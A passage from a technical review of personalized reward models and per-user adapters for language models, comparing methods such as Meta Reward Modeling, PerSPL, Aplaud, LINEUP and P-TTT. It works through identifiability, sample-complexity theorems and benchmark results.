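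In the worked example, the first comparison points in the direction (1, −0.5). Among questions of equal size, the model is then most uncertain about the one at right angles to it. The second comparison, (0.5, 1), is at right angles because 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so PReF would have chosen it. After both answers, the model is equally uncertain in every direction, so the estimate is still rough even though both answers added information.

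Existing pairs of responses rarely differ in exactly the right way, so the system generates two new responses, steering one toward each end of the chosen direction. With simulated users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. But users must answer questions written for this purpose. A service that only records reactions to its ordinary answers can't choose the pairs, so the figure for random questions is probably a better guide to how many comparisons it needs.

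### A learned starting point

Three methods from 2026 change how the model deals with the uncertainty that remains after a handful of answers. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, start each newcomer from weights w₀ that have proved to be a good starting point for other users. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, rehearses the arrival of new users during training:

1. Split a seen user's comparisons into a small support set (10 percent) and a larger query set (90 percent).
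2. Start from w₀ and take one gradient step on the support set, which gives the user's weights w_u.
3. Measure the loss of w_u on the query set.
4. Adjust w₀ and the basis functions so that this loss, after the step, becomes smaller.

A real new user then goes through the same procedure as in step 2. With no comparisons, the user's reward is the one given by w₀. Two comparisons can't push the weights to extreme values, because a single small step won't move them that far. In an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, accuracy fell most without the learned starting point.

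The step may even be too small to personalize much. Cai and colleagues describe a single update by the optimizer Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM and 0.005 on TL;DR. Adam's first update changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, however strong the evidence is. At the PRISM rate, the two comparisons in the example raise both weights from 0.5 to about 0.501, which enlarges every gap by the same factor and changes no ranking. Even if the weights moved in opposite directions, the ranking would change only on pairs where the two functions almost exactly cancel.

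With these settings, most of the benefit would have to come from a better shared reward. Yet Cai and colleagues report that accuracy for new users rose as those users supplied more comparisons. Such a tiny step could hardly produce that rise, so the adaptation in that experiment may have been stronger. Scoring new users with w₀ alone would show how much of the benefit comes from the shared reward.

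Meta Reward Modeling also gives more weight in step 4 to users whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where the threshold τ is the median user loss and γ = 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a factor of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 0.27. A high loss can mean that someone has unusual tastes or that they answer inconsistently, and a better basis could help only with unusual tastes. This may be why concentrating on the hardest tenth of users reduced accuracy overall and didn't help the worst-served users either.

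### Weights derived from a distribution

A single list of weights doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, so the corner estimate (1, 0) looks the same whether it comes from two comparisons or two hundred. Lee and colleagues address this with variational reward factorization, which represents a user as a probability distribution and derives the weights from it.

An encoder, trained across many users, reads each of the newcomer's comparisons and turns it into a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a spread, in a shared "preference space". Multiplying these distributions gives one Gaussian for the user, in which the more precise comparisons count for more. Its spread shrinks as comparisons accumulate: four equally precise comparisons halve it. Each basis function also has a Gaussian in the same space, and the user gives more weight to the functions that lie nearby. With μ for the means,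 σ for the spreads and D for the number of dimensions, the squared distance to function k is

(‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²) / D,

and a softmax over the negative distances produces positive weights that sum to one.

The newcomer's weights depend on where the encoder has learned to place people who answer in this way. Because the procedure doesn't maximize the likelihood of the newcomer's own answers, two comparisons don't automatically make the weights extreme. After the backbone has read the comparisons, the calculation takes 0.6 milliseconds per user, while fitting the weights by gradient descent takes 83 to 114 milliseconds.

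The user's uncertainty, represented by the spread σ_u, affects the weights only if the basis functions have different spreads. If they all had the same spread, the term ‖σ_u − σ_k‖² would be identical for each of them and would cancel in the softmax. Two users at the same position would then get the same weights, even if one had made 2 comparisons and the other 20.

Lee and colleagues also make the predicted probabilities more cautious when the basis functions disagree. If m is the weighted average of the functions' gaps for a pair and v is their weighted variance, the probability becomes

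σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

For a user with equal weights and gaps of 4 and −3, m is 0.5 and v is 12.25, and the probability drops from 62 to 55 percent. With all the weight on one function, v is zero and the probability doesn't change. The division never reverses the sign of m, so it can't alter which response ranks higher for given weights. It reduces the influence of pairs with a large v during training, and it affects how far the stated probabilities can be trusted. These were better calibrated than a pooled model's in most of the paper's tests.

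But v measures how much the functions disagree, not how little is known about the user. A user whose hundreds of comparisons show that they value concision and detail equally gets the same discount as a new user whose estimated weights happen to be equal.

An encoder may also fail to use additional data. Fitting the weights directly forces them to agree with the user's answers as these accumulate, but once training has ended, nothing forces an encoder's output to do so. When Bose and colleagues tested variational preference learning, an earlier method with an encoder, its description of a user hardly changed as the user supplied more comparisons.

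### Adding responses that nobody has judged

Because people's judgments are scarce but responses are easy to generate, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a large pool of unlabeled responses to the training data, using the reward model's predictions of how each user would judge them. PerSPL has the same head as LoRe. On both of its datasets with real users, it uses two basis functions whose weights sum to one, so it represents each user by a single number between 0 and 1.

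Each response in the pool is the only one to its prompt, and scores for different prompts need not be comparable, because a constant added to both scores in a pair cancels in training. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both pairs are in the right order, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the chosen response to the second, so no single threshold could separate the responses this user likes from those they dislike.

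PerSPL adds a penalty on the squared average of the two scores in each labeled pair, which pulls them toward equal distances on either side of zero, such as 0.5 and −0.5. It then fits a curve for each user that converts a response's score into the probability that the user would choose it. With a threshold of 0.8, PerSPL labels responses above 80 percent "liked" and those below 20 percent "disliked", and leaves out the rest. It retrains the reward model from scratch on the real comparisons and these guessed labels, then repeats the cycle. For a new user, the shared basis stays frozen and only that user's weights can change.

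Centering each pair on zero assumes that the average quality of the two responses is the same for every prompt. If both are excellent, one of them still gets a score below zero. Whether a person chooses a response also depends on the alternative, so "liked" isn't strictly a property of the response alone.

The centering is still necessary. In tests on TL;DR and on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings from which Xu and colleagues simulated users, adding unlabeled responses without centering lowered accuracy for seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points. With centering, adding them raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for seen users and by at most 0.6 points for new users, who gained nothing in one of the four settings.

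It makes sense that newcomers benefit least. Unlabeled responses can improve the shared basis by exposing the model to many more kinds of text. But they add no information about what a particular person wants, because their guessed labels come from the model's current estimate of that person's preferences. If two comparisons have produced a wrong estimate for a newcomer, the guessed labels will tend to reinforce it.

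## What must the data contain for the shared part to be learnable?

A new user's comparisons can only set weights on basis functions already learned from other people's choices. If nobody in the training data cares about humour, the basis may not measure it, and a new user who does care can't add it by answering more questions. The basis therefore depends on who supplied the training data as well as how much they supplied.

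### Rewards have a fixed meaning, but basis functions don't

Suppose the two basis functions measure brevity and warmth, and a user gives each a weight of 1. Replacing the second function with warmth plus twice the brevity, and changing the user's weights to (−1, 1), leaves the user's score for every response the same.

| | Original basis | Changed basis |
|---|---|---|
| First function | brevity | brevity |
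| Second function | warmth | warmth + 2 × brevity |
| The user's weights | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Reward of a response with brevity 3 and warmth 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | −3 + 7 = 4 |

The two models agree on every response, because −brevity + (warmth + 2 × brevity) = brevity + warmth. In matrix form, the new basis is M·R with

M = [1 0; 2 1] (rows separated by a semicolon),

and each user's weights change from w to (M⁻¹)ᵀw, which turns (w₁, w₂) into (w₁ − 2w₂, w₂). Any other invertible M works too, since wᵀM⁻¹·M·R = wᵀR. No amount of comparison data can favour one of these models over another, because they make the same predictions for everyone.

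In the changed basis, this user has a negative weight on a function that measures exactly brevity, yet still likes brief answers. So we can't infer a user's taste from a single weight, even when the meaning of its function is clear. Barreto and colleagues suggest interpreting each learned feature as a criterion that people use, and its weight as how much a rater values that criterion. That interpretation is justified only if there is a reason to prefer one basis over the equivalent ones. A safer test is to compare the user's total reward for two responses that differ only in brevity. It rises by 1 per unit of brevity under both models.

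Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only quantities that M can't change: the population direction and each user's complete reward direction. They point out that a basis function's resemblance to a concept means nothing by itself, because a different M can change the basis function without changing any prediction. If they need separate axes, they use the main directions in which users' rewards deviate from the population's.

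Even a well-determined direction is hard to name reliably. To define a concept such as repetition, the same researchers had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in that respect, then took the difference between the average embeddings. They did this for six concepts, giving two language models identical instructions. The two models' directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.67, where 1 means the same direction, and for repetition it was −0.25. Directions computed from two halves of one model's text had a similarity of about 0.95, so chance variation doesn't explain the difference between models.

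LoRe requires weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which excludes many choices of M, but more than one can remain. Suppose its functions are concision and detail, and users' weights range only from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8). A basis made of the mixtures at those two extremes reproduces every user's reward with weights that LoRe also allows.

### What users learn together and what each pays alone

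Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove how fast such a model learns. There are N users with n comparisons each. As in LoRe, a learned map reduces a frozen embedding of d numbers to k features, and each user has k weights. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Every user's true reward has this form, for some map in the class that training searches.
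- The users are diverse. If Θ is the k × N matrix of their weight vectors, the square of its k-th singular value is at least of order N/k. This means that along every direction of length 1 in the feature space, the users' squared weights average at least some constant divided by k.
- Two maps that give nearly the same rewards for such a diverse set of users are nearly the same map, apart from a rotation or reflection.
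- With enough comparisons, the features vary together in the sample as they do in the whole population, to within 10 percent.

With high probability, the policy trained for a user then falls short of the best policy for that user by at most about

C · √( k·L/(N·n) + (k + log N)/n ).

L measures the size of the class of reward functions, and the formula omits several constants and a small penalty term. The first part comes from learning what users share. Its denominator is N·n, so every user's comparisons reduce it. The second part comes from learning the user's own k weights, and only that user's comparisons reduce it, so adding more users doesn't help.

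If the learned map is linear, L is roughly proportional to dk + Nk, compared with Nd for separate full heads. For LoRe on PRISM, dk + Nk comes to five personal weights per user, plus 32 numbers per user when the common map is divided among all users. With ten times as many users, the 32 would fall to about three, but each user would still need five personal weights.

A new user gets almost the same guarantee if the shared features also describe that user's tastes. Park and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a worst-case error below order √(k/n), so halving this error takes four times as many comparisons from the same person.

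The theorem shows how the error scales, but it can't be used to calculate how many comparisons to collect. If rewards lie between −2 and 2, the constants omitted from the formula multiply the shared part by about ten million under the paper's definitions. The factor C also grows when the comparisons rarely include the kind of response the best policy would write.

### A dimension on which nobody differs

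The diversity assumption is easiest to see with two true features, brevity and humour. Suppose half the seen users have weights (1, 0) and the other half (−1, 0), so nobody cares about humour. Averaging the product w·wᵀ over users gives the matrix

G = [1 0; 0 0].

The zero in the lower right corner means that no choice in the data depends on humour. The second basis function could measure humour, spelling mistakes or nothing at all, and the model would predict the seen users' choices equally well. If a new user with weights (0, 1) arrives after the basis is frozen, more comparisons from this person make the estimate of their weights more precise but don't correct the basis functions.

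If everybody instead likes humour equally, the weights are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). People still don't differ on humour, but G is now [1 0; 0 1], so both features can be learned. The average of the two groups' rewards is humour, and half the difference between them is brevity. A model with signed weights can then represent a newcomer who dislikes humour, but LoRe can't if its two functions are the two groups' rewards.

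Agreement among users causes trouble when it ties two features together. If every user in the training data likes humour and warmth equally, their choices reveal only the sum of the two, and the model cannot represent a new user who wants warm but serious answers. Users' weight vectors must therefore span the whole feature space, though users need not disagree about each feature.

In practice this is a matter of degree. If only one user in 643 cares about humour, G still has full rank, but the humour function has to be learned from that one person's comparisons, so sharing doesn't help with that feature. Park and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a substantial average weight in every direction.

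### Is diversity necessary?

The preprint *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) claims that a form of diversity is necessary and sufficient for fast learning. In each round of its setup, a user from a fixed, finite group brings a prompt, the system writes several responses, the user picks one, and the system refits its model. Regret is the reward a user loses when the model's top-ranked response isn't the one the user would like best.

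The condition compares a true model p with alternatives q. Let g(x, y) be the difference between their features, and G_p the average of w·wᵀ under p. The quantity

E[gᵀ·G_p·g]

is the average squared change in users' rewards when the features change and the weights don't. Consider all alternatives whose user weights lie within a distance r of the true ones and whose recommendations cause at least a fixed amount of regret. Diversity holds if this quantity stays above some positive number for all of them, and for every possible truth p, as r shrinks to zero. In other words, no change in the features that leads to worse answers may leave everyone's rewards almost unchanged. A full-rank G_p for every possible truth is enough.

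If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows only as log(1/ε). If the condition fails, total regret after T rounds grows at least as fast as log T for any learner whose policy stays close enough to the reference model.

These rates are much faster than Park and colleagues' √(k/n) because Kang also assumes that, for every user and prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. The model then only has to identify the best response, not estimate the rewards accurately. Text rarely has such a margin, since changing one word may make no noticeable difference. Kang argues that it is reasonable to treat imperceptible differences in quality as ties.

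The argument for sufficiency has four steps:

1. Because of the gap, a wrong model causes either no regret or at least a fixed amount.
2. Under diversity, any model that causes regret also predicts users' choices worse than the truth does, by at least a fixed amount.
3. The policy never moves too far from the reference model, so it keeps producing responses that expose this difference.
4. The probability that the fitted model still causes regret therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and the expected regret adds up to a finite total.

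To show that the condition is necessary, Kang considers two possible truths with almost identical user weights and choice probabilities but different best answers. A learner can't tell them apart quickly, so it must give bad answers for a long time under at least one of them.

This second direction has a problem, because Kang proves the fast rate for fixed datasets without assuming diversity, using only the gap and some technical conditions on the class of models. The proof shows that any model causing regret predicts choices worse by at least a fixed amount, which implies diversity by the paper's lemmas. If the proof is right, diversity always holds under the stated conditions, so the log T bound never applies.

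This is probably because regret here counts only the users who supply the data. If none of them cares about humour, leaving it out of the basis doesn't increase their regret. But it does hurt a newcomer who cares about humour, so diversity is still essential for newcomers, whom Kang's theorems don't cover.

Kang's simulations don't test whether diversity is necessary either, because every simulated population is diverse. The main simulation had ten users, ten features and 400,000 rounds, with one run for each of three settings. Most of the regret came early, but the last mistake came after about 103,000 rounds (more than 10,000 choices per user) in the best run and about 380,000 in the worst.

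### More people or more comparisons?

Adding people can supply a missing direction, whereas more comparisons from the same people usually can't. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two. It limits the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its expected loss over the whole population, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

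(1/(3N)) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·N·(V_within/n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within measures how much the loss varies from one comparison to another for the same person, and V_between how much the average loss varies from person to person. More comparisons per person reduce only the first. With δ = 0.05, V_within = 0.04 and V_between = 0.01, the bound gives these values:

| People | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Largest gap |
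|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |

If 100 people have provided 1,000 comparisons in total, collecting ten times as many from the same people barely helps in learning the shared part, while spreading the 1,000 over more people helps a lot. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the error bound is smallest when each person provides one.

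But one comparison can't determine a person's weights. The bound applies to a model that already has a rule for treating each user, and doesn't show that such a rule can be learned from single answers. To cover new users, Barreto and colleagues assume that each person also supplies separate comparisons for fitting their weights, which brings back the per-person data requirement in Park and colleagues' theorem. A sensible plan is therefore to recruit many people and ask each for just enough comparisons to estimate k weights. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, accuracy for 500 unseen users rose with the number of raters.

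Their analysis also shows that when everyone has the same preferences, a model that can tell users apart generally needs more data than a pooled model to reach the same error.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

**Low-rank tastes.** Five or ten features are unlikely to describe real preferences exactly. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) bounds the error when the fit is approximate. The bound includes the squared distance between a user's true parameters and their low-rank approximation. Increasing the rank k can reduce this term, but adding users or comparisons can't.

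Eldagla and colleagues tested whether PRISM contains enough data per person to reveal a low-rank difference if one exists. Using the embeddings of real response pairs, they planted a single disagreement in which two groups of users preferred opposite ends of one direction. Accuracy was 54 percent without the planted signal and about 83 percent with a signal half the size of the typical difference between two responses. PRISM therefore has enough data to reveal a strong, simple disagreement, but weaker or more complicated ones could still go undetected. Even among synthetic users whose tastes were designed to fit the model, the method matched only about half to their own direction rather than someone else's.

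Like LoRe, Park and colleagues' method depends on what information the frozen embedding retains. The learned features must also work on responses unlike those in the training data. Barreto and colleagues tested this by having two other language models write 40 candidate answers per prompt. Simulated users preferred the personalized model's picks to the pooled model's, by a margin that grew with the number of candidates.

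The Bradley–Terry formula fixes how random choices are at a given reward gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* instead learns an average reward r and a spread s for each response. Comparisons alone can't identify these, since doubling all the rewards and spreads leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper therefore adds two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and uses the probability that a response's value exceeds each. Under its Gaussian model, these probabilities determine (r − τ₁)/s and (r − τ₂)/s. Their difference gives s, and either ratio then gives r.

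Noise can also differ between people. A careless user and a user with mild preferences both choose close to 50–50, and a Bradley–Terry model gives both small weights. The model may still rank responses correctly for each user, but the size of their rewards no longer shows how strong their preferences are.

**Stable tastes.** The theorems assume each user has one fixed weight vector. The basis can handle tastes that depend on the prompt, for instance with separate functions for brevity in code and in stories, though this increases k. It can't handle tastes that change over time. If someone prefers short answers in half of their comparisons and long ones in the other half, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two, the estimate of their weight on length approaches zero and becomes more certain as the data grow, as if they didn't care about length.

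## Does each user need an adapter inside the network?

A user head can only weigh what the backbone's embedding contains. If two responses get the same embedding, every head gives them the same score, however many comparisons the user supplies. A low-rank adapter inside the network changes how the embedding is computed, so it can keep a distinction that the shared network discards.

Suppose a layer receives two features of a response, brevity and humor, but passes on only brevity. Its weight matrix is

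W = [1 0; 0 0].

Every later layer then receives the same input for a joke and a dry answer of the same length. A rank-one update B·A, with B = (0, 1)ᵀ and A = (0, 1), turns the matrix into [1 0; 0 1], which passes the humor feature on. An adapter can't restore information that an earlier layer has removed, though. Learning from the user's data that humor matters also takes more evidence than setting a weight on a feature that the backbone already computes.

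An adapter in a reward model trains on the user's comparisons and changes the scores, while an adapter in the policy, the language model that produces the output, changes the text. A policy adapter needs no reward model and usually trains on the user's past inputs and outputs, such as articles and the headlines a journalist wrote for them. OPPU, Aplaud, LatentPersonal and LINEUP, described next, all adapt the policy, so their results may not carry over to reward models.

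### One adapter per user

OPPU (One PEFT Per User) is a method from 2024. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which means training a small set of parameters instead of the whole network. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, describe OPPU's weights as the sum of three parts:

W_u = W₀ + s₁·B·A + s₂·B_u·A_u.

W₀ is the original matrix. The adapter B·A trains on all users' data and learns the task. The private adapter B_u·A_u then trains only on user u's history, with everything else fixed, and is used for all of that user's later requests.

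Sui and colleagues tested OPPU with rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices, the query and value matrices, in each of 32 layers. Each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, so one user needs

2 × 32 × (4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096) = 4,194,304 numbers.

At two bytes each, an adapter's 4.2 million numbers take 8.4 megabytes per user, or 8.4 terabytes for a million users. Eight user weights on a reward basis take 16 bytes per user, or 16 megabytes for a million users. Private adapters can also be much larger. The version of OPPU that Li and colleagues use for their parameter count has rank 64 on seven matrices per layer, which comes to about 168 million numbers per user, 40 times as many.

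### Sharing the adapter's directions

Aplaud first trains one adapter on everybody's data and splits it by singular value decomposition into B·A = U·Σ·Vᵀ. The columns of V are the directions that the adapter reads from a layer's input, the columns of U are the directions it writes to the output, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of each connection. All users share these three matrices. User u's weights are

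W_u = W₀ + s·U(Σ + C_u)Vᵀ + α_u·β_uᵀ.

The small matrix C_u changes the strengths and can connect any reading direction to any writing direction. At rank 64 it has 4,096 numbers, compared with 524,288 for a private adapter on the same weight matrix. A variant called Aplaud+ compresses C_u further.

This saving in storage depends on the pooled adapter containing the directions on which people differ. Opposite tastes may cancel in a pooled adapter, as they can in a pooled reward model, and no choice of C_u can then supply the missing direction. Li and colleagues accept that shared directions may fall short for some users, so they add the private rank-one term α_u·β_uᵀ. But this term accounts for 81,920 of the 96,263 numbers that Aplaud+ stores per user in each layer. Over 32 layers, Aplaud+ stores about 3.1 million numbers per user, not far below the 4.2 million of rank-8 OPPU. Its advertised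 size of under 2 percent of OPPU's is relative to the rank-64 version.

Li and colleagues tested Aplaud on real people's answers to four Pew surveys and the General Social Survey. They kept the 200 respondents with the most answers from each survey, trained on 20 to 40 answers per person and held back a handful for testing. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five surveys for two language models.

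| Method | Personal numbers per layer (Mistral) | Llama-2, % | Mistral, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared LoRA | 0 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Shared AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 0 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| OPPU | 5,242,880 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| C_u alone | 28,672 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| Aplaud+ | 96,263 | 60.7 | 61.7 |

C_u alone does about as well as a full private adapter, with roughly 0.5 percent as many parameters. But AdaLoRA, a better shared adapter, comes within a point of OPPU without any personal parameters. On the General Social Survey with Mistral, AdaLoRA reached 56 percent and Aplaud+ reached 46. Aplaud+'s lead over OPPU may be somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues tried several scales for the rank-one term and reported the best result without saying whether they chose the scale on validation data.

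They also checked whether the shared directions in V are meaningful. Questions on the same topic were slightly more alike along these directions when the shared adapter was switched on. This is evidence that the directions distinguish topics, but people could still differ along other directions.

LatentPersonal, from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, reduces the personal part to one vector z_u, which it places between the two shared factors in every adapted layer:

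ΔW_u = B·diag(z_u)·A = Σ_k z_uk·b_k·a_kᵀ.

This is the adapter counterpart of a reward basis. Each b_k·a_kᵀ is a shared change to the network, and z_uk sets how strongly it applies to user u, with negative values reversing it. Unlike Aplaud, LatentPersonal trains the shared factors together with the users' vectors, so the factors can learn directions on which users disagree.

An encoder computes z_u from a few of the user's past exchanges. During training, the encoder reads some of a user's exchanges, and the adapted model is trained to predict the others. A penalty keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, to limit how much detail they store about particular exchanges. The encoder can then compute a new user's vector without further training. With one exchange, this takes 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds to train a private LoRA.

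On PRISM, the dataset of real conversations, a private LoRA trained on one exchange scored 4.05 on the paper's measure of content personalization, below both the unadapted model (4.18) and LatentPersonal (4.28). With eight exchanges, the private LoRA scored 5.23 and LatentPersonal 5.79, while putting the exchanges in the prompt scored slightly higher, at 5.84.

The main comparison does not include an adapter trained on all users together, so some of LatentPersonal's lead may come from its shared factors. Chen and colleagues address this on another benchmark, HiCUPID, where a user's own vector worked better than another user's vector, the average vector or a shared LoRA. The worse results with another user's vector are good evidence that the vector holds information specific to its user.

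### How much of a private adapter is personal?

Sui and colleagues studied what private adapters have in common, using the updates that OPPU had learned for individual users on four tasks from LaMP, a personalization benchmark. For each adapted matrix, they took the 32 main output directions, out of 4,096 possible, from one group of users. These directions captured 54 to 68 percent of the squared size of other users' updates, compared with 0.8 percent for random directions.

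Adapters trained for the same task might overlap this much even if users had nothing personal in common. To check, the researchers shuffled the training examples among made-up users and trained new adapters. The main directions of those adapters still captured 38 to 54 percent of the real users' updates. Keeping each real user's examples together adds 14 to 21 percentage points, so most of the overlap doesn't depend on who produced which examples. Even then, between a third and almost half of each update lies outside the shared directions.

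They then asked whether one fixed adapter suits all of a user's requests. For each request, they calculated how strengthening each of eight shared directions would change the prediction error, and ranked the directions by this effect. On news categorization, the rankings for two requests from the same user had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.06 for different users. For movie tagging, the figures were 0.15 and 0.01. Users have stable patterns, but differences between requests from the same user, which a fixed adapter misses, accounted for 61 percent of the variation on news and 83 percent on movies.

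A third analysis used no private adapters and instead computed a small correction to the network's internal representations from each user's history. Corrections from a user's own history also pointed in a useful direction for new requests, but those from the histories of other people with similar labels didn't do so reliably. Limiting the correction to eight directions per layer kept only 29 to 35 percent of the benefit.

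Sui and colleagues designed LINEUP around these findings. It adapts the model in two steps:

1. A shared bank holds 32 adapters of rank 4. The system averages the word embeddings in the user's history and converts the result into a score for each adapter. The current request adjusts the scores, and the system mixes four of the best-scoring adapters.
2. A personal code of eight numbers, multiplied by a shared matrix, adds a correction to the representations in one to three middle layers. Another shared matrix predicts the code from the history, and ten gradient steps on the user's examples refine it.

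The system trains only the eight numbers on the new user's data, and they take 16 bytes. The first step also needs the user's 32 adapter scores, which bring the total to 80 bytes unless the system recomputes them from the user's history. Even at 80 bytes per user plus 151 megabytes of shared parameters, LINEUP needs less space than OPPU from the 17th user onward. A million users would take about 231 megabytes with LINEUP and 8.4 terabytes with OPPU.

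The test users, 49 to 101 per task, had not contributed to the shared parameters. The table gives one measure per task. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the text the user wrote. Higher is better for every measure except the rating error.

| Task | Measure | Shared adapter | Past example in prompt | OPPU | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags | Accuracy | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.645 |
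| News categories | Accuracy | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.822 |
| Product ratings | Mean error in stars | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| News headlines | ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Scholarly titles | ROUGE-1 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Tweet paraphrases | ROUGE-1 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP had the best average score on all 12 measures in the main experiment, although two of the eight alternatives have no results for some tasks. It beat OPPU on every measure, which is strong evidence that these tasks don't require a private adapter. But some of the margins are fragile, because the ratings, titles and tweets tasks have only about one test request per user. On ratings, LINEUP's advantage over OPPU totals about three stars across 112 predictions.

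The eight fitted numbers contribute little of the gain. On movie tags, LINEUP without any personal code reached an accuracy of 0.634, above OPPU's 0.619. Adding the code predicted from the history raised this to 0.639, and fitting the code to the user's examples raised it to 0.645. The main replacement for the private adapter is a shared network that reads the user's history and the current request.

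Sui and colleagues' theory helps explain why fitting adds so little. In a simplified model with a quadratic loss, fitting one coordinate of the code is better on average than leaving it at its predicted value exactly when

(q + 2ρ)·E[d²] > σ²/n.

Here d is the distance between the predicted value and the user's best value, q measures how sharply the loss rises with that distance, ρ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the prediction, σ² is the noise in the user's data, and n is the number of examples. With q and σ² equal to 1 and almost no penalty, fitting the code is worthwhile only if the typical distance exceeds 0.32 when there are 10 examples, or 0.14 when there are 50. Fitting is worthwhile less often when the shared network predicts the code more accurately.

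Some of the apparent personalization may come from learning the task in general. On headlines, OPPU scored 0.215 after training on one past example from each user and 0.216 with the full history, which averaged 270 examples. The shared adapter scored 0.186. A model can learn little about a journalist's style from one headline, so the private adapter probably learned something about headlines in general. Similarly, LINEUP scored 0.219 after one example and 0.222 with the full history. Giving LINEUP another user's history would show how much of its gain is personal, but Sui and colleagues tried such swaps only in their analysis of corrections, before building LINEUP.

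### Adapting a reward model while it is in use

Reward models can share low-rank parameters too, as in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute a personal update directly from a user's comparisons. Their method, P-TTT, is a form of test-time training, which changes some of a model's weights while it is in use.

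In selected layers, the method changes one weight matrix. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the activations that enter this matrix at the last token of the chosen and rejected responses, and let v be a direction derived from the reward head, which the model associates with high reward. After the user's comparisons, the matrix is

W_u = W₀ + η·v·(Σ(k⁺ − k⁻))ᵀ.

This is a rank-one adapter. Each comparison contributes one step of gradient descent, but the objective is so simple that the step only requires adding and subtracting activations. The system therefore doesn't need backpropagation, the compute-intensive backward pass through the network that normally computes gradients. Suppose a user made one comparison with k⁺ = (2, 0) and k⁻ = (0, 1), so the difference is (2, −1). In the simplified one-layer case that Wang and colleagues analyze, with η = 0.5 and v of length 1, a new response with activations (1,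 0) gains 1 point and one with (0, 1) loses 0.5. If the user had chosen the other response, both changes would have the opposite sign.

In that one-layer case, the adapter is equivalent to a user head, because the change in reward is a personal vector multiplied by the response's activations. An adapter can do more than a head only when later layers process its output. P-TTT allows this by adapting every sixth layer.

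Wang and colleagues tested several ways of using four comparisons from each simulated user. In UF-P-2, users prefer either the more helpful or the more honest response. UF-P-4 adds users who value instruction following or truthfulness, and each PersonalLLM user has a different mixture of ten reward models. The table shows held-out pairwise accuracy in percent for a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
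|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Best of three methods that encode the user as a vector | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.3 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

The prompt-based model's predictions depended little on which responses the user had chosen. When Wang and colleagues reversed enough labels in the prompt to imply the opposite taste, the model changed only 14 percent of its initially correct predictions, while P-TTT changed 78 percent. On UF-P-2, the prompt-based model had reached 97 percent accuracy on its training data, so it had apparently learned shortcuts that didn't work on new pairs.

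Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling gives each user only a few weights on shared reward functions, so it is the closest comparison for the choice between a head and an adapter. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be too restrictive for complex preferences. That restriction can't explain the gap of almost six points on UF-P-2, which has only two kinds of user that a single number could distinguish. The gap seems more likely to come from the features the two methods learn, or from how far four comparisons can move the weights.

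Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward model separately for each test case, which took 6 to 10 times as long as P-TTT. They report the time but not the accuracy, so we can't tell whether a fully private reward model would have predicted these users better.

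## Do personal parameters predict real people better than a shared reward?

Low-rank heads predict simulated users much better than a pooled reward model, but the evidence that they do so for real people is weak. LoRe reports the largest gain, on PRISM, but its released code contains a formatting error that makes the right answers recognizable. A later study measured the contribution of the personal part of a low-rank reward alone and found no gain.

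A personalized model can beat a pooled one without learning anything about individuals, because its shared part is better trained. Researchers can test for this by keeping the shared part fixed and swapping only the user weights. If a person's own weights predict their choices no better than the population's weights or a stranger's, the gain doesn't come from personalization. Few experiments include this test.

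### Simulated and real users

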